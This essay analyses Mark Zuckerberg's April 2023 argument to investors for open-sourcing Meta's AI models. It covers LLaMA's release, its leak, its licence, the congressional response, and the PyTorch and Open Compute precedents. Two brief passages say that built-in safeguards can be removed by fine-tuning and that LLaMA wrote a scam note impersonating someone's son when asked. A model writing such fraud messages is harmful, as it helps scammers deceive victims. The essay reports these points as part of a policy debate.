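# Zuckerberg's April 2023 case to investors for open-sourcing Meta's AI models

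## LLaMA, its leak and Meta's position before the call

On 26 April 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, used the company's quarterly results call to tell investors why it gains from sharing its artificial intelligence models with outsiders. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta does not rent out computing power through a cloud service, so he argued that it benefits if the rest of the industry standardises on its tools and improves them. The models in question were large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. Nearly eight weeks earlier someone had put Meta's newest one, LLaMA, on the open internet without the company's permission.

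### Weights and openness

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these numbers using a great many examples. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model without its developer. In early 2023 most of the large developers kept that file to themselves. Customers of these closed models sent text to the developer's servers, through a website or a paid programming interface, and got text back. A developer that releases open weights publishes the file for download, usually without the training data and often under a licence with restrictions. Open source is an older and stricter term for software that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. Many models with open weights don't meet that definition. Zuckerberg uses "open source" for both, so readers have to check the licence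 to tell which he means.

According to a July 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, publishing a model's weights lets outsiders fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does) for far less than a new model would cost. They can also run it on their own machines, which lets a hospital or a bank keep its data to itself. The NTIA added that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or withdraw it.

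That last point has more to do with how files work than with law. The maker of a closed model can shut an account or correct the model for every user at once. A downloaded file keeps working whatever its maker does, and its holder can copy it. If a website deletes the file, people who have already downloaded it can still pass it on through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another with no central server to switch off. Built-in safeguards don't last long in other people's hands either, since, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, users can get round them by fine-tuning. The NTIA does allow that takedown requests are more effective against large models, which tend to need commercial data centres, but Meta had designed LLaMA to be small.

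### The model and its licence

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. Earlier research had worked out how best to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. The Meta team objected that this ignores the cost of using the model, which grows with every answer. A smaller model trained for longer may cost more to bring to a given standard but less overall once use is included. The earlier rule recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, or pieces of words, but the team found that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. The team trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

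All of LLaMA's training text came from sources that others could also obtain. Two filtered versions of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, made up 82 per cent of it, and the rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. Not all of this publicly available text was free of copyright. Touvron and colleagues described Project Gutenberg, one of their two book collections, as in the public domain, but described the other, Books3, only as part of a publicly available dataset. The list contains no posts from Facebook or Instagram, so Meta did not give away text that only it held when it shared the model.

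The largest model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, or just over a million chip-hours. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posted his account of these weeks as shawwn (2023), put the cost of running an A100 at around $2 an hour. At that rate, the final run cost about $2 million. The team estimated that it had used the chips for five months, which would have cost about $15 million. Both figures are rough and leave out salaries, but training LLaMA was a small expense for Meta, which planned to spend at least $30 billion that year on data centres, servers and other long-lived assets.

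Touvron and colleagues compared the models with four closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, using the scores published in those models' own papers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

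| Model | Parameters (billions) | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 60.5 | 78.9 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 280 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PaLM | 540 | 88.0 | 83.4 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 63.4 |

The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size, and it ran on a single graphics chip. The 65-billion-parameter model beat Chinchilla and PaLM on most tests of common-sense reasoning but trailed both on MMLU. The team thought this might be because it was trained on far fewer books and academic papers. A little fine-tuning on instructions raised its MMLU score to 68.9, against 77.4 for the best OpenAI model in the comparison. In February 2023, then, LLaMA did not lead the field, but it was well ahead of the models whose weights outsiders could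 already download. The team said none of those could compete with Chinchilla.

Meta (2023) announced the models on 24 February and said they would help research. Few people outside the large companies, it said, could afford to train or run such systems, and this held back work on their bias, toxicity and false statements. Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but people had to apply for access. The company would decide case by case, admitting academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It said it had chosen these terms to prevent misuse. The code and the weights seem to have had different terms. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, lists LLaMA under the GNU General Public License, a standard open-source licence, but says the models are for research use only. The weights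 were therefore not open source by the strict definition, and a company could not build a product on them without breaking the licence, which matters for any argument that Meta would profit from wide adoption.

### The leak

The arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March 2023, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent, a file that let others download the models through BitTorrent, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The four models could fit on an ordinary hard drive, since they totalled 240 gigabytes, according to Jack Clark's *Import AI 320*. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to Meta's official version, compared it with the leaked version and found that they matched.

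Meta had little time to contain the leak, by Presser's account. While he waited for the torrent to download, he found among the files a working link to Meta's own servers, apparently the one Meta had sent the leaker after approving an application. He told others, and within two hours, at about two in the morning, Meta had shut the link off. Ninety minutes later, Presser writes, he had copied everything to a storage service that charged nothing for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people then used it. Presser had also compiled Books3, one of the two book collections Meta had used to train the models.

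*Runaway LLaMA* (2023), an item in an AI newsletter, recounts that other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models, and that Meta filed takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes one request, which described the copy as an unauthorised distribution that infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub took that user's copy offline. By the middle of March, people were running the smaller models on laptops, where such requests could not remove them.

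Meta did not deny the leak or apologise for the release. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but said, "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". The company was defending its right to share weights with people it had chosen, while using copyright against everybody else. This position was much narrower than a case for letting the whole industry build on the weights.

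### The argument over the leak

The Verge quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," and called the decision to open-source such models a terrible idea. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money. The worry was that anyone could now produce persuasive messages in bulk without a company that could monitor them or close their account.

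Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted the premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, and that they knew of no documented case of malicious use apart from a research study. They explained that the hard part for spammers is finding the few people who will fall for a message, and that making messages easier to write does not help much with that. They proposed that if reports of malicious use stayed absent over the following months, people should lower their estimate of the risk. The test was reasonable, but weaker than it appears, because successful fraud often goes unreported and victims seldom know which model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor took no position on whether companies should open-source their models.

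Others argued that access would make the technology safer, since more people could look for faults and work on remedies. Meta had given the same reason for releasing LLaMA, and the leak extended access to researchers it had turned down or never heard of. But Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that if people ignore the terms on which a company shares its work, others will find it harder to release anything. The Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned a version of LLaMA kept to the licence and held back their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, so they gained less from the leak than people who ignored the licence.

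Most criticism of Meta's precautions came later. In June, six weeks after the April call, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg that the leak had been predictable. They reported that when asked for a note in which the writer poses as someone's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. But they accepted that open models can help safety research and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Clark had predicted a leak at the end of February, when he bet his readers $100 that the weights would be on a torrent service within six months.

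Clark, who worked at the rival developer Anthropic, thought Meta was using "open access" to set itself apart from competitors. He called the release a kind of race to the bottom, from the tightest control over models to their widest distribution. He did not claim that this was necessarily bad, and he expected people to do a good deal of useful science with LLaMA. The Verge suggested that Meta benefits when these systems have fewer bugs, so it will gladly pay to build one and let others find the problems. Both explanations appeared weeks before Zuckerberg gave investors his own.

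### Meta's business and the February call

Nearly all of Meta's money came from advertising. Meta's *Earnings Call Transcript* for 1 February 2023 reports that the company took in $32.2 billion in the last quarter of 2022, including $31.3 billion from advertising in its Family of Apps segment, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Its other segment, Reality Labs, develops virtual- and augmented-reality devices and software, and ran at a heavy loss. The results include no line for cloud computing or access to language models, so Meta was not giving away something it had been selling when it gave researchers LLaMA.

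Meta's revenue had fallen in 2022 for the first time, and Zuckerberg told investors that he did not expect growth to return to its old pace. He named 2023 the "Year of Efficiency". Meta had laid off about 11,000 people and would now remove layers of management and drop weaker projects. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, lowered the forecast for the year's total expenses by $5 billion, to between $89 billion and $95 billion, and the forecast for capital expenditure from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. Reuters' headline, "Meta stuns Street with lower costs, big buyback, upbeat sales", listed the lower costs first. Li still planned to expand computing capacity for AI significantly, but she said that the returns on that investment would guide later spending. Shareholders focused on costs would probably ask what Meta gained from giving away a model it had paid to train.

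Nobody asked that question in February. Zuckerberg said he wanted Meta to become a leader in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and a Morgan Stanley analyst asked what it might do for users and advertisers. He talked about products such as images, video, avatars and tools for people who make content for the apps. His main concern was cost. He said a single image or chat reply cost cents or fractions of a cent, and Meta had to lower that before it could serve many more people. Touvron and colleagues had designed LLaMA with the same problem in mind, but Zuckerberg did not mention the model, which Meta announced three weeks later.

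The February transcript, which condenses some of the answers, contains no mention of open source. The closest Zuckerberg came was a remark about mixed reality, which overlays digital objects on a view of the room. He said that Meta was setting the industry standard for the technology and that he expected its next device to make it the baseline for every headset. He already saw value in having other companies follow Meta's lead, but he was talking about a product that Meta sold. April was the first 2023 earnings call on which he made the commercial case for sharing models. The February transcript does not show whether he had made it to investors before 2023.

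## What Zuckerberg told investors on 26 April 2023

Meta's finances had steadied by the April call. Meta (2023) reported first-quarter revenue of $28.6 billion, 3 per cent more than a year earlier. It lowered its forecast of total expenses for the year to $86–90 billion, from $89–95 billion in February. In March it had announced about 10,000 further layoffs. The table gives the main figures in billions of dollars.

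| | First quarter 2022 | First quarter 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Other Family of Apps revenue | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reality Labs revenue | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Total revenue | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| Family of Apps operating income | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Reality Labs operating loss | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Total operating income | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Advertising brought in 98 per cent of Meta's revenue. Reality Labs' sales halved to $339 million, which Susan Li attributed to weaker demand for the Quest 2 headset. The division's loss of almost $4 billion used up more than a third of the Family of Apps' profit, and Meta expected it to lose more in 2023 than it had in 2022.

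The company kept its plan for capital expenditure at $30–33 billion. Li divided this spending into ordinary computing, the AI that ranks posts and advertisements, and generative AI. Most of the AI money went on ranking, where Meta could measure the return. Generative AI was at an earlier stage, and she said it was too soon to tell how much it would add to spending. She gave no figure for LLaMA. The model took about $15 million of chip time, roughly eight hours of losses at Reality Labs, which lost about $44 million a day that quarter. No analyst asked what LLaMA had cost, perhaps because the sum was so small.

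### The prepared remarks

Zuckerberg began discussing openness about eight minutes into the call, after describing what Meta wanted to do with AI. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he started with the recommendation systems that already supported the business. He said AI recommendations from accounts people did not follow now made up more than 20 per cent of what they saw in their Facebook and Instagram feeds. AI recommendations had also raised time spent on Instagram by more than 24 per cent since the launch of Reels, Meta's short videos. He then turned to generative AI, saying he hoped to introduce billions of people to "AI agents", programs that could answer questions or deal with customers on someone's behalf. Meta was also exploring chat in WhatsApp and Messenger and tools for making images, he said.

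Zuckerberg then argued for sharing the technology that these products would run on. He said most companies training large language models had business models that led them to a closed approach, while Meta saw an opportunity to help create an open ecosystem. He thought that if Meta did this, much of the industry would standardise on the open tools and help improve them. That would make it easier for other companies to connect their software to Meta's products, and would keep those products at the leading edge.

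He gave four examples of Meta's openness. The first was LLaMA, which he said Meta had released to researchers that quarter. He said it had proved popular and outperformed larger models, which was true on many tests but not all. The others dealt with images: Segment Anything, which outlines the objects in a picture; DINOv2, which turns a picture into a numerical description that other programs can use; and Animated Drawings, which makes children's drawings move. He said Meta had "also open sourced" these three, along with their training data and weights. The "also" could easily have led a listener who had not read LLaMA's licence to think that any company was free to build on it, but LLaMA's weights were not open source.

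### Sharing the infrastructure and keeping the products

Two of the nine analysts who asked questions followed up on these remarks. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs said that earlier waves of technology (social websites, then mobile phones) had produced many "walled gardens", services whose owners control what outsiders can do. He asked how Zuckerberg might set priorities or invest to make AI more open.

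Zuckerberg answered by separating Meta's products from the technical infrastructure that supports them. He said Meta had never published the code of its main products but had often shared its infrastructure, for example through the Open Compute Project, which Facebook began in 2011 to share designs of data-centre hardware. Companies that sell cloud services try to keep their infrastructure software proprietary, he said, but Meta has no such service, so it is "way better" off if the industry standardises on the tools it uses. Meta can then adopt other people's improvements, and in some cases wide use also lowers the price of what it has to buy. He said this put Meta in a different position from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He expected Meta to open-source more of its "lower level models and tools", while the products built on them would stay specific to Meta.

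His explanation fits the three companies he named better than it fits OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had set off the rush into generative AI. OpenAI had a reason to keep its models closed even without a cloud business, because it sold access to them. This doesn't weaken his argument, because in April 2023 Meta sold neither cloud computing nor access to language models. But Meta's incentive to share depends on its staying out of both businesses, which is a stricter condition than the one he gave.

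His answer also treated basic language models as infrastructure without giving a reason. That classification isn't obvious, because people using a chatbot deal directly with the model's output, whereas Instagram users never notice the design of a server rack. Six weeks after the call, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA, or the language model underlying it, would be the engine behind AI agents for small businesses and creators, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. A model could be infrastructure and still account for much of a product's quality, in which case a competitor who downloaded it would get a good part of the product too. On the call, Zuckerberg said Meta would develop the rest "in a way that creates unique value", but he didn't say how much of the value would lie in the rest. He also didn't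 answer the investment half of Sheridan's question or estimate the cost of building an open ecosystem.

### The question about new revenue

Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Meta would make money from sharing its AI models. He asked whether outside developers would connect to its apps and raise engagement and revenue there, or whether sharing could lead to other businesses, such as paid APIs and partnerships.

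Zuckerberg again began with a precedent, this time PyTorch, the software for building and training neural networks that Facebook created and released as open source. He said it had generally become the industry's standard tool, and that this had been very valuable to Meta. The best developers elsewhere now used the same tools as Meta's own engineers, so Meta could easily bring their inventions into its systems. He returned to Open Compute as a second example, which had brought in both new ideas and savings from scale. He saw a similar benefit in sharing AI models, "a kind of backend infrastructure advantage" with possible connections to products.

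If Meta published a language model, someone outside the company might find a way to run it with less memory or on a cheaper chip. Meta's engineers could apply the method without adapting it to a different system, because Meta would be using the same model or one built in the same way, and each reply would then cost Meta less. In February Zuckerberg had told investors that cost was the main obstacle to offering generative AI to many more people, and by the middle of March outsiders had the smaller LLaMA models running on laptops. He did not use the laptop example in April, which would have illustrated his case well but was awkward because the leak had put the weights in so many hands.

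Zuckerberg expected Meta to make money from AI through its apps. He hoped there would be other sources of revenue but said it was too early to know what they were. Earlier in the call, when a Morgan Stanley analyst asked about advertising, he had described three ways AI could bring in money: more engaging services would create more room for advertisements, AI could make the images for them, and agents could answer customers for tens of millions of small businesses that cannot afford staff to do it. None of these requires Meta to give a model away. Sharing models was supposed to make the underlying technology better and cheaper.

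The paid interface that Sandler suggested could weaken Zuckerberg's case for open-sourcing, though neither man pointed this out. If Meta charged developers for access to its models, free copies would compete with the paid service, and Meta would have some of the same reasons as OpenAI to withhold the weights. Zuckerberg left the possibility of such a business open by saying that he hoped for other opportunities.

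Zuckerberg ended by acknowledging that, although he had been talking about an open ecosystem, Meta had "only really" made LLaMA available to researchers. He hoped to make much of the company's upcoming work more open, and said Meta would need to figure out how. He was therefore defending a policy that Meta had not yet adopted for its main language model. LLaMA's licence barred companies from using it in their business, so they could not standardise on it.

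### The argument in steps

Together, the three passages form one argument, listed step by step below. Quotation marks show Zuckerberg's own hedges, and italics show the two steps that his argument requires but that he did not state.

1. "Right now", "most" of the companies that train large language models have business models that lead them to keep their work closed.
2. Meta sells no cloud service, so it has no need to keep its infrastructure software to itself, and "to some degree" it has different incentives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.
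3. *A basic language model belongs with the infrastructure and not with the products.*
4. "If" Meta can help to create an open ecosystem, then "I think" "much of" the industry will standardise on the open tools and improve them.
5. Meta uses the same tools, so it can take in those improvements, which "should hopefully" keep it at the leading edge.
6. Other companies' use of the tools can "in some cases" lower Meta's costs.
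7. Shared tools make it easier for other companies to connect with Meta's products, although these are "potential" integrations.
8. *These gains are worth more to Meta than whatever it loses when competitors use its models.*
9. Therefore Meta "generally" has an incentive to open-source "some of" its basic models, and "I would expect" it to help build an open ecosystem.

Zuckerberg was most certain about the past, saying without qualification that Open Compute had worked really well. Most of his hedges came when he turned from hardware and programming tools to models. His argument depends on an analogy between the two, but he offered no evidence that outside improvements to a language model had saved Meta money. LLaMA had been released only two months earlier, so there could hardly have been much evidence to offer.

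Zuckerberg skipped the eighth step, which matters most to a shareholder. He listed what Meta would gain but not what it might lose if, for example, a rival social network built a better assistant from Meta's model. That loss might well have been small in April 2023, when several companies had stronger models than LLaMA and a rival could pay one of them for access, but a better Meta model would be more valuable to a rival.

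His argument is also narrow. It gives a reason to share models that Meta has already decided to train for its own apps, but no reason to train them. It covers only some "basic" and "lower level" models, terms he did not define. Meta could have released an older or smaller model and kept its best one private without contradicting anything he said on the call.

### The metaverse, the share price and the press

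Zuckerberg spent about two minutes of his prepared remarks on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds he had renamed the company after in 2021, and a little over one minute on open source. He said the "narrative" that Meta was moving away from the metaverse was inaccurate, and that the company had worked on both AI and the metaverse for years and would continue to. He added that the two supported each other, since headsets rely on computer vision and AI agents could use the avatars, or digital figures, that Meta had already developed.

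As evidence of progress, he said that people had created more than a billion avatars, that twice as many Quest store titles had made at least $25 million in revenue as a year earlier, and that more than half of the headset's daily users spent over an hour on it. He did not say how many daily users there were. Reality Labs' revenue had fallen by half. But Meta also forecast larger losses from the metaverse, which supports his denial that the company was quietly giving up on it.

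Meta's shares rose 12 per cent in after-hours trading that evening. Robison (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg denied the ‘narrative’ that he’s ditching the metaverse*, linked the rise to better-than-expected results and plans to cut operating expenses. The shares were up 14 per cent the next day, which added more than $10 billion to Zuckerberg's fortune. Pendleton (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s wealth grows $10 billion after Meta’s shares catapult 14%*, attributed the rise to strong first-quarter sales. Neither article mentions the remarks on open source, and there is no evidence that the case for sharing models moved the price. Investors learned of the sales, the lower expense forecast and an outlook of $29.5–32 billion for the next quarter's revenue on the same afternoon, and any of these could have moved it.

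Robison's report for Fortune that evening led with Zuckerberg's denial about the metaverse and with the phrase "AI agents", which she noted had not come up on any of Meta's earnings calls in 2022. She gave the number of avatars as 1 million, but the figure in the transcript is more than a billion. Her report focused on what Meta would build and whether it was changing direction. The analysts showed more interest in openness, but Sheridan and Sandler each asked only one question about it and had no chance to follow up.

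### What the call left out

No one in the transcript mentions the leak. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had made LLaMA available only to researchers. That was true of Meta's own distribution, but anyone had been able to download the leaked weights for nearly eight weeks. He and the analysts also didn't discuss how people might misuse a released model, what testing Meta had done before the release, or whether Meta would hold back a model it judged too dangerous. The press release that accompanied the results has a long paragraph on risks to the business, which mentions the metaverse, privacy law and security breaches, but not AI.

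The leak was relevant to the commercial case, though an executive on an earnings call has little reason to bring up a subject that nobody asks about. It had shown that Meta could not reliably limit a model to the people it chose once it had sent them the weights. It had also given Meta an early look at what outsiders would do with a capable model, which was what Zuckerberg was asking investors to value.

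The questions came from Congress instead. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, sent Zuckerberg nine of them about the leak and asked for answers by 15 June. They wanted to know:

- whether Meta had assessed the risk that the model would spread beyond the people it approved, how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them;
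- what it had done since the leak to track the model's use, including in fraud aimed at its own users;
- whether it had considered keeping the weights and giving researchers access through a programming interface or a restricted system of its own;
- whether it had a policy for withholding models above a certain size or level of ability;
- whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts or other data.

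The question about a policy for withholding models would also have been a good one for an analyst to ask, since the answer would have shown how far Meta meant to take its openness. The senators also noted that Meta described the event as a leak while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called open models key to Meta's commercial success. They seem to have been implying that Meta didn't much mind the leak, but they gave no evidence for this, and Meta's takedown requests count against it. Their description of the release as "unrestrained and permissive" was also too strong, since Meta approved each applicant. Their complaint about thin documentation was better founded. They wrote that LLaMA's paper reported measurements of bias but had little on preventing abuse, and that OpenAI had published far more about GPT-4.

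Meta does not appear to have published a formal reply to the senators' letter. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. The following week, VentureBeat cited a report by The Information that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

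Several researchers and executives thought the letter was misguided. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models and that he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He said governments often do better to regulate how people use a technology than who can get it. He added that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model, so LLaMA's release would not have made much difference. That model was new in June, however, so it is weak evidence of what the leak changed in March. Vipul Ved Prakash, the head of Together, argued that spammers had cheaper ways to write their messages. He had built a widely used anti-spam system, so he knew the subject, but his company was also developing open models based on a copy of LLaMA's training recipe and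 stood to lose from restrictions.

Blumenthal returned to the letter at a hearing on 25 July, a week after Meta released LLaMA's successor, but did not mention a reply to it. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he says that the second version came with more documentation of safety work, but that Meta's business decisions seemed to have been driving its agenda. Zuckerberg's April remarks fit that description, since every benefit he had listed was to Meta's tools, costs or products. A business motive doesn't make a release dangerous, though, and the witnesses were more worried about later models than about LLaMA. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, said that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited", but that he was very concerned about where things would stand in two or three years. Yoshua Bengio, a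 computer scientist who had supported open source throughout his career, wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous, so that developers would have to evaluate them carefully before release.

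## Whether sharing models could pay Meta back

Zuckerberg expected sharing to bring outside improvements, cheaper components and easier connections to Meta's products. A well-known argument about the economics of software suggests a fourth benefit, which he did not mention on the call.

### Cheap complements

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, set out this argument in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on his blog, Joel on Software. A complement is a product that people usually buy with another, such as petrol for a car. When a product's complements get cheaper, demand for the product rises, so cheaper flights to Miami increase demand for hotel rooms there. Spolsky concluded that smart companies try to turn their complements into commodities, which are interchangeable products that competing sellers offer at the lowest price they can sustain. Microsoft licensed its operating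 system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to other computer makers. Competition among computer makers drove down the price of computers, and Microsoft sold more copies of the system.

Spolsky used the same idea to explain why profit-seeking companies paid programmers to write free software. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) linked to Spolsky's essay when he listed Meta among those with commercial motives for supporting open models.

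Language models complement only some of what Meta sells. A small business might buy more advertisements that open a WhatsApp chat if a cheap model could answer the customers who reply. But a model that Meta runs inside Instagram is one of its own inputs, so Meta gains only if the model gets cheaper to run. A chatbot that people open instead of Instagram is a substitute, and cheaper models would help companies that offer such chatbots. One of Spolsky's own examples is a failure. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the servers did poorly and the company's new owner dropped them.

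### What Open Compute saved

Zuckerberg cited two precedents, and the company has claimed a specific saving for only one of them, Open Compute. In January 2014 Facebook said that its Open Compute designs had saved it $1.2 billion over three years on data centres, servers and the energy to run them. It did not publish the calculation or say how much of the saving, if any, came from sharing the designs rather than from designing its own hardware.

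Much of the benefit probably came from the designs themselves. When Facebook launched the programme in 2011, it reported that its new data centre in Prineville, Oregon, used 38 per cent less energy than its existing facilities for the same work and cost 24 per cent less. No outsider had yet contributed, so Facebook would have made those savings even if it had kept the designs secret.

Sharing a server design can add to the savings through volume. If several large companies order servers built to one design, manufacturers can make more of them and have to compete for the orders. This works for hardware because someone has to build every server. A file of model weights costs almost nothing to copy, so a million extra users do not make it cheaper for Meta. Any similar saving would have to come from what a model needs to run, such as chips and software.

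### Who built PyTorch

PyTorch is a closer precedent because it is software that AI developers use directly. More than 18,000 organisations had used it by 2022, according to ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation*. Developers had built more than 150,000 projects on it, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). In September 2022 Meta handed control of PyTorch to a new foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the new foundation's board, and Meta kept PyTorch as its main framework.

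In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) used the transfer to study how control affects outside firms' willingness to contribute. The transfer changed who decided PyTorch's future, but anyone could use and alter the software before and after it. Yue and Nagle collected the public record of commits, or batches of changes to the code, from April 2020 to September 2023. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles. They compared employees of outside firms with people who had no known company affiliation, and chip makers with other firms. As a further check, they used contributors to TensorFlow, Google's rival software, which went through no such transfer. The table shows who contributed to PyTorch over the whole period.

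| Company | Contributors | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 52,851 |
| Nvidia | 65 | 4,028 |
| Quansight | 22 | 3,703 |
| Google | 44 | 1,614 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 1,473 |
| Amazon | 47 | 1,081 |
| Intel | 83 | 1,058 |
| AMD | 29 | 695 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 41 |
| ByteDance | 6 | 8 |

Meta's employees made more than 70 per cent of all commits. After the transfer, outside firms' participation rose by about 25 per cent and stayed higher, but the whole increase came from chip makers. Cloud providers and companies that use PyTorch in their own products contributed at the same rate as before. Meta contributed less, though the draft is inconsistent about how much less. The abstract describes a small decrease, while the introduction describes a sharp drop after an initial rise.

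Yue and Nagle's explanation is that a chip maker has to spend money to make its chips work with PyTorch, and loses that investment if whoever controls PyTorch stops cooperating. A shared board reduces that risk. The result is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the announcement and set off a rush for AI chips, which might have led chip makers to put more work into PyTorch anyway. The comparison with TensorFlow only partly deals with this problem, since developers were already moving from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

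Zuckerberg was right that PyTorch brought in outside work, but Meta was still writing most of the code. Much of the outside help came from chip suppliers, which is useful to Meta because it can bargain better if its software runs on several companies' chips. Meta's competitors contributed little. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made eight commits in three and a half years, and Google's contributions only made PyTorch work with Google's own chips. Commit counts don't measure the benefit Zuckerberg stressed most, the ease of adopting other people's inventions, and nobody has put a reliable figure on it.

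The increase also followed Meta's decision to give up control. But Meta kept control of LLaMA and its licence, so companies thinking of investing in LLaMA had the same reason for caution as chip makers had before 2022.

### What comes back from a weight file

Because people can read program code, an outsider who finds a mistake in PyTorch can send a correction of a few lines, which a maintainer can check and merge into the version everyone uses. Weights can't be corrected this way, because fine-tuning can slightly change billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which changes did what. Developers can average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of a model, sometimes with good results, but they have to test the combination as a whole. When Meta trains a new model from scratch, it also loses the changes outsiders made to the old weights. It can mostly keep techniques, such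 as a cheaper way to run a model or a better way to fine-tune it, and the software for doing either.

Both kinds of technique appeared in the weeks after the leak. On 10 March 2023 the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest model from roughly 14 gigabytes to 4 but made it somewhat less accurate. Three days later researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of that smallest model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They had paid OpenAI less than $500 for one of its models to write 52,000 examples, and the computing for the fine-tuning cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five students on the team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

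Alpaca is weaker evidence for Zuckerberg's argument than its low price suggests. The students compared the two models on only a small set of instructions, and the training examples came from a closed model, so the project depended on OpenAI as well as Meta. Stanford had also obtained LLaMA with Meta's permission, so Meta could have achieved this result by sharing the model only with researchers.

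On 4 May, eight days after the earnings call, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, who argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. He called Meta the one clear winner. Most of the new work used LLaMA's architecture, he wrote, so nothing stopped Meta from building that work straight into its products. An employee of a competitor was thus describing the first benefit Zuckerberg had named. But the researcher was trying to persuade Google to work more openly, and he described what Meta could do without giving an example of Meta having done it.

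Clear examples of Meta benefiting from outsiders' work on its models are still hard to find. The nearest is the software that runs them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from October 2026, works with programs that began outside the company, including llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang. Meta therefore did not have to write all the software that developers need to use its model, but it did write some. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists vLLM among the tools to which Meta contributes. Meta also wrote its own code for SGLang that speeds up individual operations by as much as 3.95 times, although the gain for the whole system on one AMD chip was 3 per cent. These programs also run models from Meta's competitors, who benefit just as much. None of this shows that Meta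 has trained a better model because of something outsiders did with LLaMA, and Meta doesn't appear to have published an estimate of what their work has saved it.

Sharing weights does even less to help products connect. A business's customer-service agent exchanges messages with WhatsApp through a programming interface that works the same way whichever model writes the replies. The nearest thing to a standard for connecting software to language models is the request format that OpenAI, a closed developer, designed for its paid service. Both llama.cpp and vLLM can accept requests in that format.

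### A worked example

The potential saving was still large compared with what LLaMA had cost. Nobody outside Meta knows the real saving, but as an illustration, if outside improvements cut Meta's planned capital expenditure of $30–33 billion by 1 per cent, the company would save $300–330 million a year.

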